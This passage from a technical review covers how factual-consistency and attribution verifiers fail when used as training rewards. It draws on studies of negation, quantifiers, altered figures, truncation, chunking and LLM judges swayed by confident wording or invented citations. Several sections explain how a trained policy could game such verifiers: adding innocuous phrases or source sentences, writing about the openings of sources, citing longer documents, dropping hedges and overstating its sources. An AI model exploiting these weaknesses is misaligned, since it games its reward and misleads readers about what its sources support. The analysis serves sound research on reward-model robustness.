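The three other models got at most 11% of the non-entailed pairs right. All four models were trained on MNLI, a collection of premises and hypotheses. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI's test set, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this weakness. People also find the pairs somewhat hard, but they don't lean towards judging them entailed. Online workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, and three linguists averaged 97%.

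BERT's results also varied by template. It accepted every swap of subject and object, which is the first change in the lamp example. When a hypothesis turned a report into a fact, as in going from "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" to "The lawyer saw the banker", BERT rejected it only 22% of the time. When a hypothesis dropped a word such as "probably", BERT rejected it 8% of the time. These two templates are the most relevant to attribution, because an answer that leaves out "said" or "probably" claims more than its source.

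The training data explain much of this. In only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, the hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these, so a model that accepts them all is right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears. Accepting all the remaining pairs is right 94% of the time. McCoy and colleagues expect the same problem in any NLI dataset that crowdworkers write.

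Training BERT on an additional 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, largely removed the weakness. BERT then scored close to 100% on all parts of HANS. The improvement carried over unevenly to sentences unlike the added ones. In one run, the added data included passive sentences only in pairs that the model should reject, and BERT then rejected every correct rewording of a passive sentence. On a separate set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the animals swapped), its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

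These scores describe models from 2019 and earlier and don't apply to the verifiers developers now use as rewards. TRUE's T5-XXL has about 100 times as many parameters as the BERT model in the test. MiniCheck's training data also include documents changed just enough that they no longer support a statement, a kind of counterexample that MNLI lacks.

More recent evidence suggests that surface cues still matter. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small network to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called an example easy if the network was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. Six checkers, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini as a judge, all did best on easy examples and poorly on hard ones. Mislabelled examples may account for part of the gap, because a wrong label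 can turn an easy example into a hard one.

### Negation

An entailment model may miss that a "not" has disappeared, or it may treat the word "not" itself as a sign of contradiction.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) found the second error in a sample of 100 mistakes by one of the best entailment models of the time. The amount of word overlap misled the model in 29% of them. In another 13%, a word such as "no" or "not" led it to predict contradiction when the right label was entailment or neutral.

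They then appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so every label stays the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, where guessing scores 33%. Appending "and true is true" cut accuracy to 47.2%, so most of the drop has little to do with negation. Across the six models in the study, the phrase with "not" lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points more than the phrase without it.

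For an attribution verifier, this bias mainly causes false rejections, because a supported statement loses its reward when the entailment model labels it a contradiction. Mislabeling a neutral statement as a contradiction doesn't change the verdict, since both labels count as "unsupported".

The altered claim about the lamps, which drops "not", is an example of the first error. The shortcut from MNLI would help here, since a model that predicts contradiction whenever a negation disappears would reject the claim, although for the wrong reason. The shortcut stops being useful when the source is longer than a sentence or two, because almost any long text contains a "not" somewhere. The verifier then has to work out what the "not" applies to.

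*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests understanding of negation with questions instead of entailment pairs. Crowdworkers took Wikipedia passages that contain a negation and wrote three new versions of each: one paraphrased the negated statement, one changed what the negation applies to, and one made the statement affirmative. They also wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four versions of the passage. Changing what the negation applies to changed the answer to 70.6% of the questions, and removing the negation changed it for 77.7%. A model that overlooks these edits will get many answers wrong.

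The dataset has 14,182 questions and more than 200 expressions of negation, including prefixes and phrases such as "in the absence of". The best model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained on the dataset, answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.5% for people. The researchers also measured consistency, the extent to which a model answers correctly across closely related versions of a passage. The model scored 42.2% for consistency and people scored 81%. This suggests that many of the model's correct answers didn't depend on understanding the negation.

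Current language models appear to do much better on plain negations. The judges in Leung and colleagues' 2026 test rejected nearly all the claims that a planted negation had made false. But that result doesn't measure how often the judges reject a correct sentence because it contains "not".

### Quantifiers

A quantifier such as "some" or "all" relates two sets. Let A be the set of lamps and B the set of things that failed. The quantifiers then have these meanings:

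- **"All the lamps failed"** means that every member of A is also in B.
- **"More than 25 lamps failed"** means that A and B have more than 25 members in common.
- **"Some lamps failed"** means that A and B have at least one member in common.

With 40 lamps, the first statement implies the second, and the second implies the third, but none of the reverse implications holds. A verifier therefore has to identify which of two statements is stronger, and it can't do this from the words they share.

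Naik and colleagues tested models on phrases such as "more than" and "less than", using sentences from algebra problems. A premise that mentions 350 pounds of cement entails "less than 750 pounds" but contradicts "less than 350 pounds" and plain "750 pounds". Swapping the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair makes it neutral. Annotators judged 98% of a sample trivial for people. On the full set of 7,596 pairs, the six models scored between 21% and 31%, worse than guessing.

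The same study also tests replacing one word with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The models correctly labelled between 6% and 36% of these pairs as contradictions, so their error rates were 64% to 94%. Those rates are only an upper limit on false acceptances, because they count neutral labels as errors, and a neutral label would be correct for an attribution verifier.

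Both tests used models that predate BERT. The more recent evidence on phrases such as "more than" comes from the work on changed figures described below.

### Checkers built for factual consistency

Tests of summary checkers are more realistic when they alter actual summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries in which people had found unsupported content, each paired with a minimally edited version that corrects it. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword summaries without changing the facts. A good checker should raise its score for the corrections and leave it almost unchanged for the rewordings.

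GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, came closest to this. The scores from QuestEval, an older checker that compares answers to questions about the source and the summary, hardly changed after the corrections. Harmless edits greatly changed the scores from SummaC, which is built on an entailment model, and from AlignScore and UniEval, another trained checker. For some checkers, harmless edits changed the score more than corrections did. GPT-4 may have accidentally changed the meaning of some summaries, though the researchers think this was rare.

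MiniCheck and UniEval were especially sensitive to negation that leaves the meaning intact, and often gave lower scores to summaries reworded this way. One summary said that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day. The reworded version said that the author did not realize the test was not on the day they thought. The reworded sentence is also clumsier, so negation may not be the only cause of the lower scores. Still, the effect is in the same direction as the bias Naik and colleagues found in 2018, and MiniCheck is one of the verifiers that developers might realistically use as a reward.

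The researchers also found that adding short, innocuous phrases without factual content to a summary can raise a checker's score. The average scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as after a factual correction. This gain was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by large and small language models. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave barely changed.

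Scoring each sentence of an answer separately wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the phrases also did well alone. They scored over 0.2 higher on average than the summaries they replaced, so adding one could raise the average for a whole answer. Adding a random sentence from the source to an unsupported summary also made most of the checkers score it much higher, although the error was still there.

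The effect on training depends on whether the reward uses MiniCheck's score or its verdict. In an example that Ramprasad and Wallace picked because the change was large, an added phrase raised MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim from 0.005 to 0.49. MiniCheck counts a statement as supported at 0.5, so a reward based on verdicts would have stayed at 0, while one based on scores would have risen by almost half its range.

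### Changed figures

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested how changing a claim's numbers affects ten larger language models, five commercial and five open. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and trained small ones to resist the changes.

Both studies test veracity prediction, in which a model is given a claim and some evidence and predicts whether the claim is true. This task overlaps with attribution when the evidence is enough to determine the answer, but the model may also use information learned in training.

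The claims are real ones that fact-checkers had rated, and the evidence leaves out the summaries of their verdicts. The researchers made true claims false by changing the figures in them. In the 2025 study, for example, they raised a figure by 10% and wrote it in words. The table shows how often models rejected the altered claims; they wrongly accepted the rest. The last row instead shows how often models accepted the original true claims.

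| Change | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | Qwen3-8B trained on unaltered claims | Qwen3-8B trained on altered claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure, in words | 86.4% | 86.1% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
| Wrong figure with "about" | 93.5% | 92.7% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| Range that excludes the true figure | 92.0% | 93.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Random figure of the same length | 89.2% | 90.1% | 12.5% | 99.5% |
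| Minus sign added | 33.3% | 39.2% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Figure hidden behind # signs | 19.7% | 17.0% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| True claim, unaltered (accepted) | 76.2% | 78.1% | 95.8% | 93.2% |

The two large models accepted between 7% and 14% of the claims with a definite wrong figure. Their low scores come from the minus signs and the hidden figures. The researchers read the reasoning of two other models, which took minus signs for typing errors and filled in hidden figures from the evidence. The reward alone wouldn't discourage a policy from using either trick, though the policy would gain little if readers could see at once that something was wrong.

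The small model trained on unaltered claims shows the same pattern as models tested on HANS. It accepted 95.8% of the true claims and about nine in ten of the same claims with wrong figures. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary training teaches a model to judge a claim by how it looks instead of comparing it with the evidence. The model may even have learned what true claims in this collection look like and made little use of the evidence. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did far better than chance on NLI datasets when given only the hypothesis.

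Stricter checking can lead a model to reject more true claims. In 2025, Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt of Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. The model then rejected 90% of wrong figures written in words, up from 78%, but accepted only 71% of unaltered true claims, down from 86%. Harmless changes can also cause false rejections. Without such examples in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of true claims with exact figures, but only 44% when the figures were replaced with ranges that contained them.

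Training on altered claims didn't produce a general ability to compare numbers either. The 2026 study also used VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit, so the claim stays the same while a number in the source changes. This is closer to attribution, because the verdict depends on one short source. Qwen3-8B got 91.0% of these items right before training on altered claims and 78.4% afterward. In pairs that differed only by a number, the trained model wrongly confirmed the claim for 31.5% of the sources that refuted it, up from 8.4% before training.

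Many of the new errors involved quantifiers. For example, the model classified the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million" as supported by a source that gave $24.9 million. It had learned to check whether two figures were roughly equal, which was enough for the altered claims in its training data. Training on both datasets removed the problem and gave about 98% accuracy on each.

### Which errors a policy can use

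False acceptances are the errors a policy can exploit, but a false acceptance doesn't by itself earn an unsupported claim more reward than a supported one. If a verifier gives "The inspector told the harbour board" and "The harbour board told the inspector" the same score, the policy gains nothing by swapping the roles. Under a KL penalty, the best policy would swap roles in the same share of such sentences as the starting model.

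Training encourages the unsupported claim when it scores higher than the accurate one, or when another part of the reward favours it. Suppose the program also rewards answers that match an expected answer, and the expected answer wrongly says that all the lamps failed. A verifier that can't tell "some" from "all" would not penalise that claim. The innocuous phrases in Ramprasad and Wallace's study raise the score directly, without help from another part of the reward.

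False rejections can't reward unsupported text, but they still affect what a policy writes. Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.9 to a correct sentence without a negation and 0.7 to an equally correct sentence with one. At β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of the first sentence over the second by e², or about 7.4. The policy may learn another wording that keeps the information, such as "The keeper left the broken lamps in place", or it may leave the fact out. An answer about a medical trial could then omit that the drug had no effect on survival, and the support rate wouldn't reveal the omission. The policy may also reword or omit correct statements with "some", "about" or a range of figures if the verifier scores them lower.

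The two kinds of error do the most harm together. If a verifier lowers the score of "The keeper had not replaced them" because of the "not", and fails to detect that "The keeper had replaced them" contradicts the source, the false sentence gets a higher reward than the true one. Separate accuracies for supported and unsupported pairs can't show how often this happens. For a verifier used as a reward, the altered claim's score minus the original's, calculated for each pair of claims, is more informative.

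Even that measure can't establish whether a policy would find the weakness. The researchers chose the changes and applied them to every sentence, whereas a policy learns only from the sentences it writes. The HANS sentences come from templates, and few language models would write "The doctor near the actor danced" in answer to a question. A policy may also raise its score in a way none of these tests covers, such as copying the source word for word, which a verifier should accept.

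## Tests on long sources: truncation and splitting into chunks

Many of the tests above pair a statement with a short source, sometimes a single sentence. But a citation can point to a court judgment, a meeting transcript or a scientific paper, and many verifiers can't process a text that long at once. The software then has to drop part of the source or split it up, and either choice affects which statements earn a reward.

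### Why verifiers cut their input

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Classifiers based on BERT accept at most 512 tokens, as *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) notes. BERT learns a separate code for each position in the input and has none for positions after the 512th. The source and the statement must fit within this limit together.

Memory also limits input length, because these models compare every token with every other, and doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. T5 models, such as TRUE's, have no fixed maximum input length because they encode the distances between tokens instead of their positions. But in the *MiniCheck* experiments, TRUE's model received only 350 tokens at a time, to fit on the two available graphics processors.

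The table also includes two versions of HHEM, a checker from the company Vectara.

| Verifier | Source text it reads at once |
|---|---|
| SummaC | 1 sentence by default |
| AlignScore | About 350 words |
| TRUE's T5-XXL | 350 tokens in the MiniCheck experiments |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | About 500 words |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | Up to 32,000 tokens, including the statement |
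| HHEM-1.0 | Up to 512 tokens, including the statement |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | No fixed limit |

How a verifier handles a long source depends on its code. A common setting truncates the source, keeping the beginning and silently dropping the end. SummaC, AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck models split the source into chunks instead. HHEM-2.1-Open processes the whole text, and its developer, Vectara, tells users to ignore the warning that the input is too long.

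### Two errors from one cut

Suppose a source about the Harwick lighthouse has 3,000 tokens and the verifier has a 512-token limit. The verifier reads slightly less than the first 17% of the source, because the statement also counts toward the limit. Near the start, the source gives the range of the new lamp as 20 miles. The sentence at token 1,900 is about the cottage needing a new roof. Near the end, a correction changes the misprinted 20 miles to 12.

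- **Evidence outside the window:** The source supports the statement "The cottage needs a new roof", but the verifier rejects it because it never reads the relevant sentence.
- **Correction outside the window:** The verifier accepts "The new lamp has a range of 20 miles", although the full source contradicts it.

If supporting sentences were spread evenly through the source, the verifier would miss the evidence for 83% of the supported statements that rest on a single sentence. The figure would be lower for news articles, which usually put the main points first. If a claim and its correction fell at independent random positions, the verifier would see the claim without the correction in 14% of cases and both in 3%.

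Vectara's results suggest that a longer input limit helps, but they don't isolate its effect. In a set of answers to questions, HHEM-1.0 detected 16% of the unsupported ones and HHEM-2.1-Open detected 54%. Vectara attributes the improvement to the longer limit. But *Hallucination Detection*, Vectara's later analysis of the same benchmark, includes at least a thousand items with sources under 1,024 characters, or roughly 250 tokens. Those would fit into either model, so other differences between the two versions probably matter too.

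### Splitting the source and keeping the best score

The usual remedy is to split the source into chunks, score the statement against each one and keep the highest score. For chunks d₁ to dₘ and a verifier M, the score of a statement s is

max{M(d₁, s), …, M(dₘ, s)}.

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes this procedure for AlignScore. The Russian version of the checker in *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) still uses it, with overlapping chunks.

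Splitting can also improve accuracy. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found in *SummaC* that entailment models trained on sentences failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. In one example, a model read a whole document and gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the document didn't support the third sentence. When the model compared each summary sentence with individual document sentences, the best scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposed the error.

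The benefit of splitting depends on how the entailment model was trained. With a model trained only on MNLI, splitting the source into pairs of sentences raised balanced accuracy from 57.4% to 71.2%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 73.1% to 72.5%. Splitting is also slow, which slows training. SummaC checked about 430 documents a minute, while a classifier that read each document once checked 6,200.

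Keeping the best score also gives the verifier more chances to accept an unsupported statement. Suppose it wrongly accepts such a statement on 2% of chunks, and the 3,000-token source has ten chunks of 300 tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. For a 14,700-token source, which has 49 chunks, the chance is 62.8%. To keep the overall rate at 2% with ten chunks, the rate per chunk would have to fall to about 0.2%. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but it would reject more supported statements.

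Errors on different chunks are only approximately independent, because the same model checks the same statement every time. If a phrase in the statement causes the error, the verifier may make it on all ten chunks or on none, and in that extreme case the overall rate stays at 2%. If no two chunks trigger an error for the same statement, the overall rate is 20%, the highest possible. Overlapping chunks share text, which makes their errors more correlated. The error rate also probably varies between chunks, since a passage on the statement's topic is easier to mistake for support than one on another subject.

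Because a single outlier can determine the best score, Laban and colleagues built a second version of SummaC that sorts the scores from all source sentences into 50 bins and passes the counts through a small trained layer. On their benchmark, with the threshold tuned for each dataset, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. The *MiniCheck* experiments used paragraphs as chunks and did not tune the threshold for each dataset. There, the trained version reached 62.1%, compared with 67.9% for the version that keeps the best score.

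Splitting doesn't solve the misprint problem either. The first chunk supports a range of 20 miles, so the statement gets a high score however clearly the last chunk contradicts it. Laban and colleagues gave the trained version of SummaC the contradiction scores too, but this changed its accuracy by less than half a point with either of these entailment models. Their benchmark consists of news summaries, so the result may not apply to long documents with corrections or exceptions.

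### Claims that need several chunks

A statement can also fail because its evidence is spread over several chunks. In one of MiniCheck's training examples, a stadium in Tijuana used to hold 1,500 people, and renovations doubled its capacity. Together, these facts support the claim that it holds 3,000. If they fall into different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim, so a verifier that judges every chunk correctly still rejects it.

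MiniCheck's synthetic training documents had no more than about 500 words, so all the evidence fitted into one chunk. In eight of its ten test datasets, the average source has fewer than 1,000 words, and Tang, Laban and Durrett note that none of the datasets requires combining widely separated evidence. MiniCheck's accuracy figures are therefore little help in judging how well it checks claims that depend on evidence from several chunks.

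*Luna* (2024) presents a checker that scores each token of an answer separately in every window and then combines the results, so one window can support the first half of a sentence while another supports the second. This reduces false rejections, but it might create a new kind of false acceptance. If one window contains the fact that the inspector arrived in March and another the fact that the keeper resigned, every word of "The keeper resigned in March" has some support, though the source doesn't support the sentence.

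### A stress test on long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers on 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of legal judgments and 100 summaries that each draw on several computer science papers. The sources averaged 6,131, 10,840 and 14,652 tokens respectively. A 512-token window would cover 3% to 8% of a source of average length.

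For each summary sentence, a program built short snippets from the most similar source sentences and their neighbours. The checker scored the sentence against every snippet, and the program kept the best score. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck instead received whole documents in the main test. GPT-4o then made seven kinds of supposedly harmless edits to every summary, following Ramprasad and Wallace's method. The table gives the legal summaries' average scores for four of the seven kinds.

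| Version of the summary | MiniCheck | AlignScore | SummaC (best score) | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Shortened | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Reworded with negations | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

AlignScore's average score fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, while MiniCheck's hardly changed. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source raised the average score in 16 of the 18 combinations of checker and dataset, so a reward based on these scores would encourage padding.

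The large drops after negation are harder to interpret because some of the lower scores may be correct. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summaries, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues point out that this check looks at single sentences and can misread legitimate negations, but the edit in their own published example does change the meaning. The original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says that they do not.

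Scores also depended on how much source text the verifier received. MiniCheck's average for the unedited legal summaries fell from 0.84 with whole documents to 0.53 with three-sentence snippets. For the story summaries, it fell from 0.56 to 0.15. People wrote both sets of summaries, so many of the low scores are probably false rejections. AlignScore's average on the legal summaries rose from 0.36 with one-sentence snippets to 0.64 with five-sentence ones. Mujahid and colleagues treat such increases as improvements, but they had no human labels showing which sentences the sources supported, so some of the increase could be false acceptances.

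Most checkers also gave lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of a story or judgment. Such sentences tend to be general, with evidence scattered through the source. For the computer science papers, many checkers gave such sentences higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

### Longer windows and language-model judges

A verifier with a longer window doesn't need to cut the source, but it may still use the text poorly. Vectara split two sets of summaries by source length, at 4,608 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens), and tested HHEM-2.1-Open on each part. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the balanced accuracy and the share of unsupported summaries detected, both of which Vectara published.

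| Sources | Unsupported summaries accepted | Supported summaries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, shorter | 47.4% | 90.5% |
| Interviews, longer | 67.2% | 92.4% |
| Council meetings, shorter | 65.5% | 92.4% |
| Council meetings, longer | 33.2% | 90.4% |

The checker accepted about nine in ten supported summaries in every group. It accepted unsupported summaries more often for longer interviews, but less often for longer council meetings. Length therefore can't be the only cause, and the longer transcripts may differ from the shorter ones in other ways. Vectara, which sells HHEM-2.3 and ran the test itself, reports that the model had almost the same balanced accuracy on short and long interviews (78.5% and 78.2%).

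The general models that developers use as judges usually accept far more text than these checkers, so a single cited page rarely needs truncation. A judge may still overlook parts of the page. Mujahid and colleagues cite earlier work on the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make less use of information in the middle of a long input than at its beginning or end, but they didn't measure this effect in verifiers. It could cause the same two errors as truncation, since a judge could overlook either the evidence or the correction.

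*DocScope* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about long documents. Among the questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly, it gave a complete chain of evidence for only 29.06%, and its evidence was completely unreliable for 19.02%. A model judging citations might likewise reach the right verdict without finding all the relevant passages, though *DocScope* did not test this.

Some sources are too long even for verifiers with large context windows. *LongNovel* (2026) tests error detection in summaries of novel excerpts that run to about 100,000 tokens, three times what the largest MiniCheck model accepts. Finding the errors requires comparing passages from different chapters.

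### What a policy could gain

With a truncating verifier, a policy gets more reward by writing about the openings of its sources. Suppose each answer contains one statement, which scores 0.9 if it is based on the first 512 tokens of a source and 0.1 if it is equally accurate but based on later text. At β = 0.2, optimization then multiplies the odds of the first kind over the second by e⁴, or about 55. This happens even if the policy has no information about the truncation. The resulting answers may be fully supported and still leave out most of what the sources contain, or repeat an early figure that the source later corrects.

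When the verifier keeps the best chunk score, a policy could raise its support rate by citing longer documents, without changing its statements. In the example with independent errors, an unsupported statement passes 2% of the time with a one-chunk source and 62.8% of the time with a 49-chunk source. The policy could also give the verifier more text by citing every passage it has. The gain would be smaller if the errors were strongly correlated, and the council meetings show that longer sources can reduce false acceptances. A policy that can cite only short passages of equal length can't gain by choosing longer documents.

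Best-chunk scoring also discourages statements that combine evidence from distant parts of a source, because it can reject them even when the full source supports them. A policy could avoid these false rejections by reporting isolated facts, each supported by a single passage. Its support rate would rise, but readers would lose the comparisons and overall conclusions.

These studies tested verifiers on existing or edited text and didn't train a policy to exploit the verifiers' limits. In a medical training study, longer evidence raised the support rate from 0% to 35.7%, but this change doesn't by itself show an exploit. A more direct test would record where in the sources the evidence for a policy's statements lies, before and after training. A shift towards the openings of sources could also occur without exploitation, because openings often contain the main points. A second training run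 with a verifier that processes whole sources would help distinguish these explanations.

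## Tests of language-model judges: confident wording, invented authority and prior knowledge

Truncation rarely affects language-model judges, but a judge's verdict may change because a statement sounds certain, names an expert, or matches what the judge learned in training. None of these shows that the source supports the statement.

### Confident wording and invented authority

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, measured how often a judge picks the wrong one of two answers when the wrong one sounds more confident or authoritative. They built 500 pairs of answers for each bias, using questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that targets popular misconceptions. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the answers without changing their central claims. In the confidence set, it made the wrong answers assertive, as in "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously",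 and left the right ones plain or hedged. In the authority set, it added invented citations to the wrong answers. For example, one answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as documenting that phones die if charged past 100%.

The judge saw the question and both answers in random order and had to pick the correct answer, so guessing would score 50%. The table also shows two remedies, a warning and self-critique. With the warning, the prompt describes the bias beforehand and tells the judge to consider only the factual content. With self-critique, the judge chooses an answer, analyses whether the bias influenced its choice, and then chooses again.

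| Judge | Wrong answers made | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authoritative | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authoritative | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authoritative | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

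The judges did much worse on the authority set, where Gemma was no better than guessing. But the judges had no source to consult, so some errors may come from not knowing the answer rather than from bias. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the answers before rewriting, so the two can't be separated directly. Gemma got 7.2% of the confidence set wrong, and that set draws on the same collection of questions. If the two sets were equally hard, not knowing the answer would explain at most about 7 points of Gemma's 49% error rate on the authority set.

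Judges may have made some of the remaining errors because they marked down hedging in the correct answers, not because they trusted the citations. The paper's main text describes the correct answers in the authority set as unembellished, but according to its appendix, the model rewrote them to be casual or hedged. One published example ends with "not totally sure though".

The gains from the warning are also hard to interpret. In the authority set, the wrong answer is always the one with the invented citation, so a judge could be right every time by choosing the answer without a citation. A fairer test would include pairs in which the correct answer has the citation. Without such pairs, a warning that seems to work might just make the judge penalize citations in general, which would be a serious fault in an attribution verifier.

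Self-critique corrected only 28 of the 106 authority pairs that Claude first got wrong, while the warning corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude typically recognized that the citation was invented and the claim false, but found no bias because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. The prompt may have contributed, since it told Claude to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. When the critique prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on the authority set rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. The 80.8% figure may be the most relevant to training, because developers don't know in advance which style a policy will adopt.

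### Assertive wording when the judge has the document

A judge that is given the source can check a statement against it, so style should matter less. An invented citation should even count against the statement, because it adds a claim that isn't in the source, namely that a certain study exists.

Assertive wording still had some effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which gave judges a document and two summaries with the same content. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rewriting one summary in a more assertive tone raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points. Even where the verdict stayed the same, an automated comparison classed 48% to 67% of the judges' explanations as echoing the added confidence.

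Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding increased the shift to between 8 and 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suspect that an assertive tone earns credit under criteria such as fluency. The shift fell to between 0 and 2 points when the judges first wrote notes that quoted the relevant passages and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

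Part of that improvement comes from judges declaring more ties. Before any assertive rewriting, judges using the notes called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs a tie, but almost none with the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict for equal summaries, but the result doesn't show how well the procedure works when one summary is less accurate. The study also gives no confidence intervals, and its judges decided which summary was better overall, not whether the document supported each statement.

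### How judges treat hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced *EMBER*, a benchmark that is closer to a verifier's task. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a single answer, which it grades as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to existing answers, and people checked the edited answers. The table shows how often judges accepted 844 GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct.

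| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

Expressions of confidence never raised the acceptance rate, so a policy would gain nothing by adding them to correct answers. Hedges lowered the rate for every judge except GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o also rejected more of the incorrect answers when they were hedged, 88.6% instead of 82.1%, which suggests that it treated hedging as a sign of error. Hedging barely affected human graders, who in a smaller test judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones correctly.

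These judges are from 2024 or earlier, and the penalty may be smaller in newer ones. In the 2026 confidence set, where wrong answers were assertive and right ones were plain or hedged, judges still chose the right answer at least 92% of the time. But the judges were comparing two answers, which may hide a penalty that would matter when they grade one answer at a time.

GPT-4o's results illustrate what such a penalty would do in training. Adding a hedge to the correct answers changed 19.4% of its verdicts from acceptance to rejection and 0.4% from rejection to acceptance. If a policy's prompts follow the same pattern and the starting model hedges half of its answers to each prompt, the factor of 148 at β = 0.2 nearly eliminates hedges on 19.4% of the prompts and makes them nearly universal on 0.4%. Hedges stay at 50% on the rest, so the overall share falls to about 41%.

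The decline could be steeper in a real network, which shares its parameters across prompts. In this example, when the hedge changes the reward, it does so downward about 98% of the time. The policy may therefore learn to drop hedges in general, including on prompts where they don't lower the reward.

Whether that makes the policy overstate its sources depends on whether a hedge expresses the writer's own doubt or doubt stated in the source. In "I'm not sure, but workers finished the Harwick lighthouse in 1874", the doubt is the writer's. Without the hedge, the source still supports the statement, though readers lose a warning that the answer might be wrong. But if the source says that damp may have damaged the lamp, "Damp damaged the lamp" claims more than the source does.

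A judge that compares the strength of the two claims would reject the overstatement, and the policy would keep the "may". But if the judge marks down "may" and also misses its removal, training rewards the policy for turning possibilities into facts. The phrases in *EMBER* mostly express the writer's doubt, so its results show the first fault but not the second. BERT showed the second fault in the HANS tests, where it rarely detected that "probably" had been dropped.

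A judge that notices missing qualifications could still distort answers if it penalized hedging. As with negations, the policy might omit hedged findings, and the answer as a whole would then make the evidence look more certain than it is.

### Labels that judges use without mentioning them

Signs of authority can also come from outside the statement. The judges in Leung and colleagues' test, for example, received the web address of each cited page along with its text. An address can show that a page belongs to a university or a personal blog, although who owns the page doesn't affect whether it supports the statement.

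In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether source and date labels affect a model's choice between two answers. On 100 pairs of explanatory answers from Reddit, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human expert and the other as from an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o, which chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. With the same date labels, the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 58% and 42%. Some of the other effects were only 3 to 7 percentage points, which is weak evidence from 100 pairs.

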